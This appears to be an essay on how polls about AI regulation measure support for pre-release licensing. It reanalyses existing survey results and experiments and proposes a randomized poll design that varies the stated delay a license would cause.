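Support fell when the proposal meant giving up some national control. When no trade-off was mentioned, 83% wanted to slow the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental work) until its risks were better understood. Only 47% supported international cooperation on it, and 34% did when Fathom specified that the United States would have to cede some control. Only that last 13-point drop came from mentioning the loss of control, because the 83% was for a different proposal.

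The result most relevant to pre-release approval is about AI products for children. Verified safety for these products was at or near the top of Fathom's list of priorities, with 90% calling it important. Yet Fathom reports that the public split between requiring verification before launch and allowing faster release with ongoing monitoring. People still cared about children's safety, but the second option offered a quicker way to get some of the same protection. If approval before release can't win clearly on one of the public's top priorities, it might also struggle against monitoring or compulsory testing for frontier models. Opponents of licensing would be wise to propose one of those alternatives instead of no rules.

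#### What a number would add

No published poll on AI rules appears to include a rule's cost in dollars or the length of the delay it would cause. The closest are the 2023 polls on a six-month pause in AI development, but the delay in those polls was the policy itself, so people who wanted AI to slow down had reason to support it.

The missing number is important because people differ in how long they would wait. Let *T* be the longest delay a person would accept in return for a license. Support for a license that causes a delay of *d* is then:

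share in favor at delay *d* = share of people whose *T* is at least *d*

As the delay *d* grows, support can only fall or stay the same. Suppose, for illustration, that 85% of people would accept a delay of one month, 65% six months and 40% two years. A question with the phrase "even if it causes delays" could then produce any result from 40% to 85%, depending on the delay people imagined. The result would not show how long a delay the public accepts, though supporters would quote it as proof that the public accepts delay.

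The formula assumes that everyone sees delay as a drawback. A longer delay might, up to a point, make a license more attractive to people who want AI to slow down. Total support could therefore stay flat, or even rise, as the delay grows from one month to six. That would mean some people support licensing because they want to slow AI down.

Pollsters could defend a figure in months more easily than one in dollars, because any estimate of how much a license would add to the price of AI products would be little better than a guess. Delay is also the usual complaint about approval, and a figure in months makes it clear that different licenses would cause different delays. A three-month check before release would delay each model by three months without necessarily lengthening the time between models. A license to train could lengthen that time if developers had to wait for permission before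 starting each new project.

### Experiments

Randomized experiments avoid most of these problems, but the ones on AI policy have tested other questions. The closest is Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, which found a preference for safety over innovation of about 56% to 44% overall. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States.

That 56% understates how people chose when safety and innovation were in direct competition. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same goal. Someone who had to pick between two safety proposals would always pick one and reject the other, so these pairs pull the average toward 50%. If *x* is the share who chose safety when the goals differed, then:

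0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × *x* = 56%

This gives an *x* of about 60.5%. The figure for Americans alone is probably higher, because their preference was stronger than average. Inattentive respondents, who chose more or less at random, probably also pulled the result down. Still, six in ten is well below the eight in ten that Fox found with both of its questions, partly because people in the experiment also had to consider who would write the rules and whether they would apply internationally.

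The wording was also more balanced than in most polls, because people read passages of similar length on AI's benefits and risks before each set of choices. For warfare, the benefits included a battlefield advantage, and people still preferred safety about as strongly as they did for policing and the workplace. That is mildly encouraging for supporters of regulation, since military advantage is a large part of the argument about competing with China. But the proposals didn't mention China or how much innovation people would lose by choosing safety.

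Other experiments bear less directly on whether support holds. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, describes an early experiment in which Americans read different messages about a U.S.-China AI arms race. GovAI concluded that anyone who wants to warn the public about such a race has to explain the policy trade-offs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, to find out why AI has not become a polarizing issue. They studied what people know and believe about AI's economic effects, not what they would pay for regulation. Still, their sample shows that researchers can run an experiment large enough to detect small effects of price or delay.

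### A fair question about a license

A pollster could combine a stated delay with random assignment in a question such as this one:

> Some people have proposed requiring companies to get a federal license before releasing their most advanced AI models to the public. The government could refuse or take away the license if a company did not meet safety requirements. Suppose this would delay each new model by about six months. Supporters say the government could stop a dangerous model before it hurt anyone. Opponents say people would have to wait longer for useful new products. Would you support or oppose requiring this license, or are you not sure?

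The question specifies who would need the license, when they would need it and what the government could do. The 2023 questions left each of these at least partly unclear. It includes one argument for each side, of about the same length, and lets people say they aren't sure. It doesn't mention bioweapons, red tape or any politician by name. Supporters of licensing could hardly make their case without the phrase "dangerous model", though someone could object that it is loaded.

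The pollster would then vary the delay at random. A quarter of respondents would read nothing about a delay, and the rest would read about a delay of one month, six months or two years. Half of each group would read a different argument from the opponents, that "companies in China could take the lead." Comparing the halves would show whether China or the wait for new products reduces support for a license more. If support were 75% with no stated delay and 50% with a two-year delay, the pollster could report that the delay lowered support by 25 points, which no existing poll on AI licensing can do.

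With 2,000 respondents, each of the four delay groups would have about 500 people. Two groups of that size would have to differ by about eight points before chance became an unlikely explanation, as in a test of the word "license." The comparison between the two opposing arguments would have about 1,000 people on each side, so a gap of about six points would be enough. Detecting a five-point effect of delay would take roughly 5,200 respondents, which is expensive but well within the range of existing academic surveys.

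Afterward, the pollster could ask all respondents to choose between the license and a rule that requires safety tests but lets the company decide whether to release a model. The question would have to mention a delay for the testing rule, since tests also take time. Otherwise only the license would have a stated drawback, and the question would again be unbalanced.
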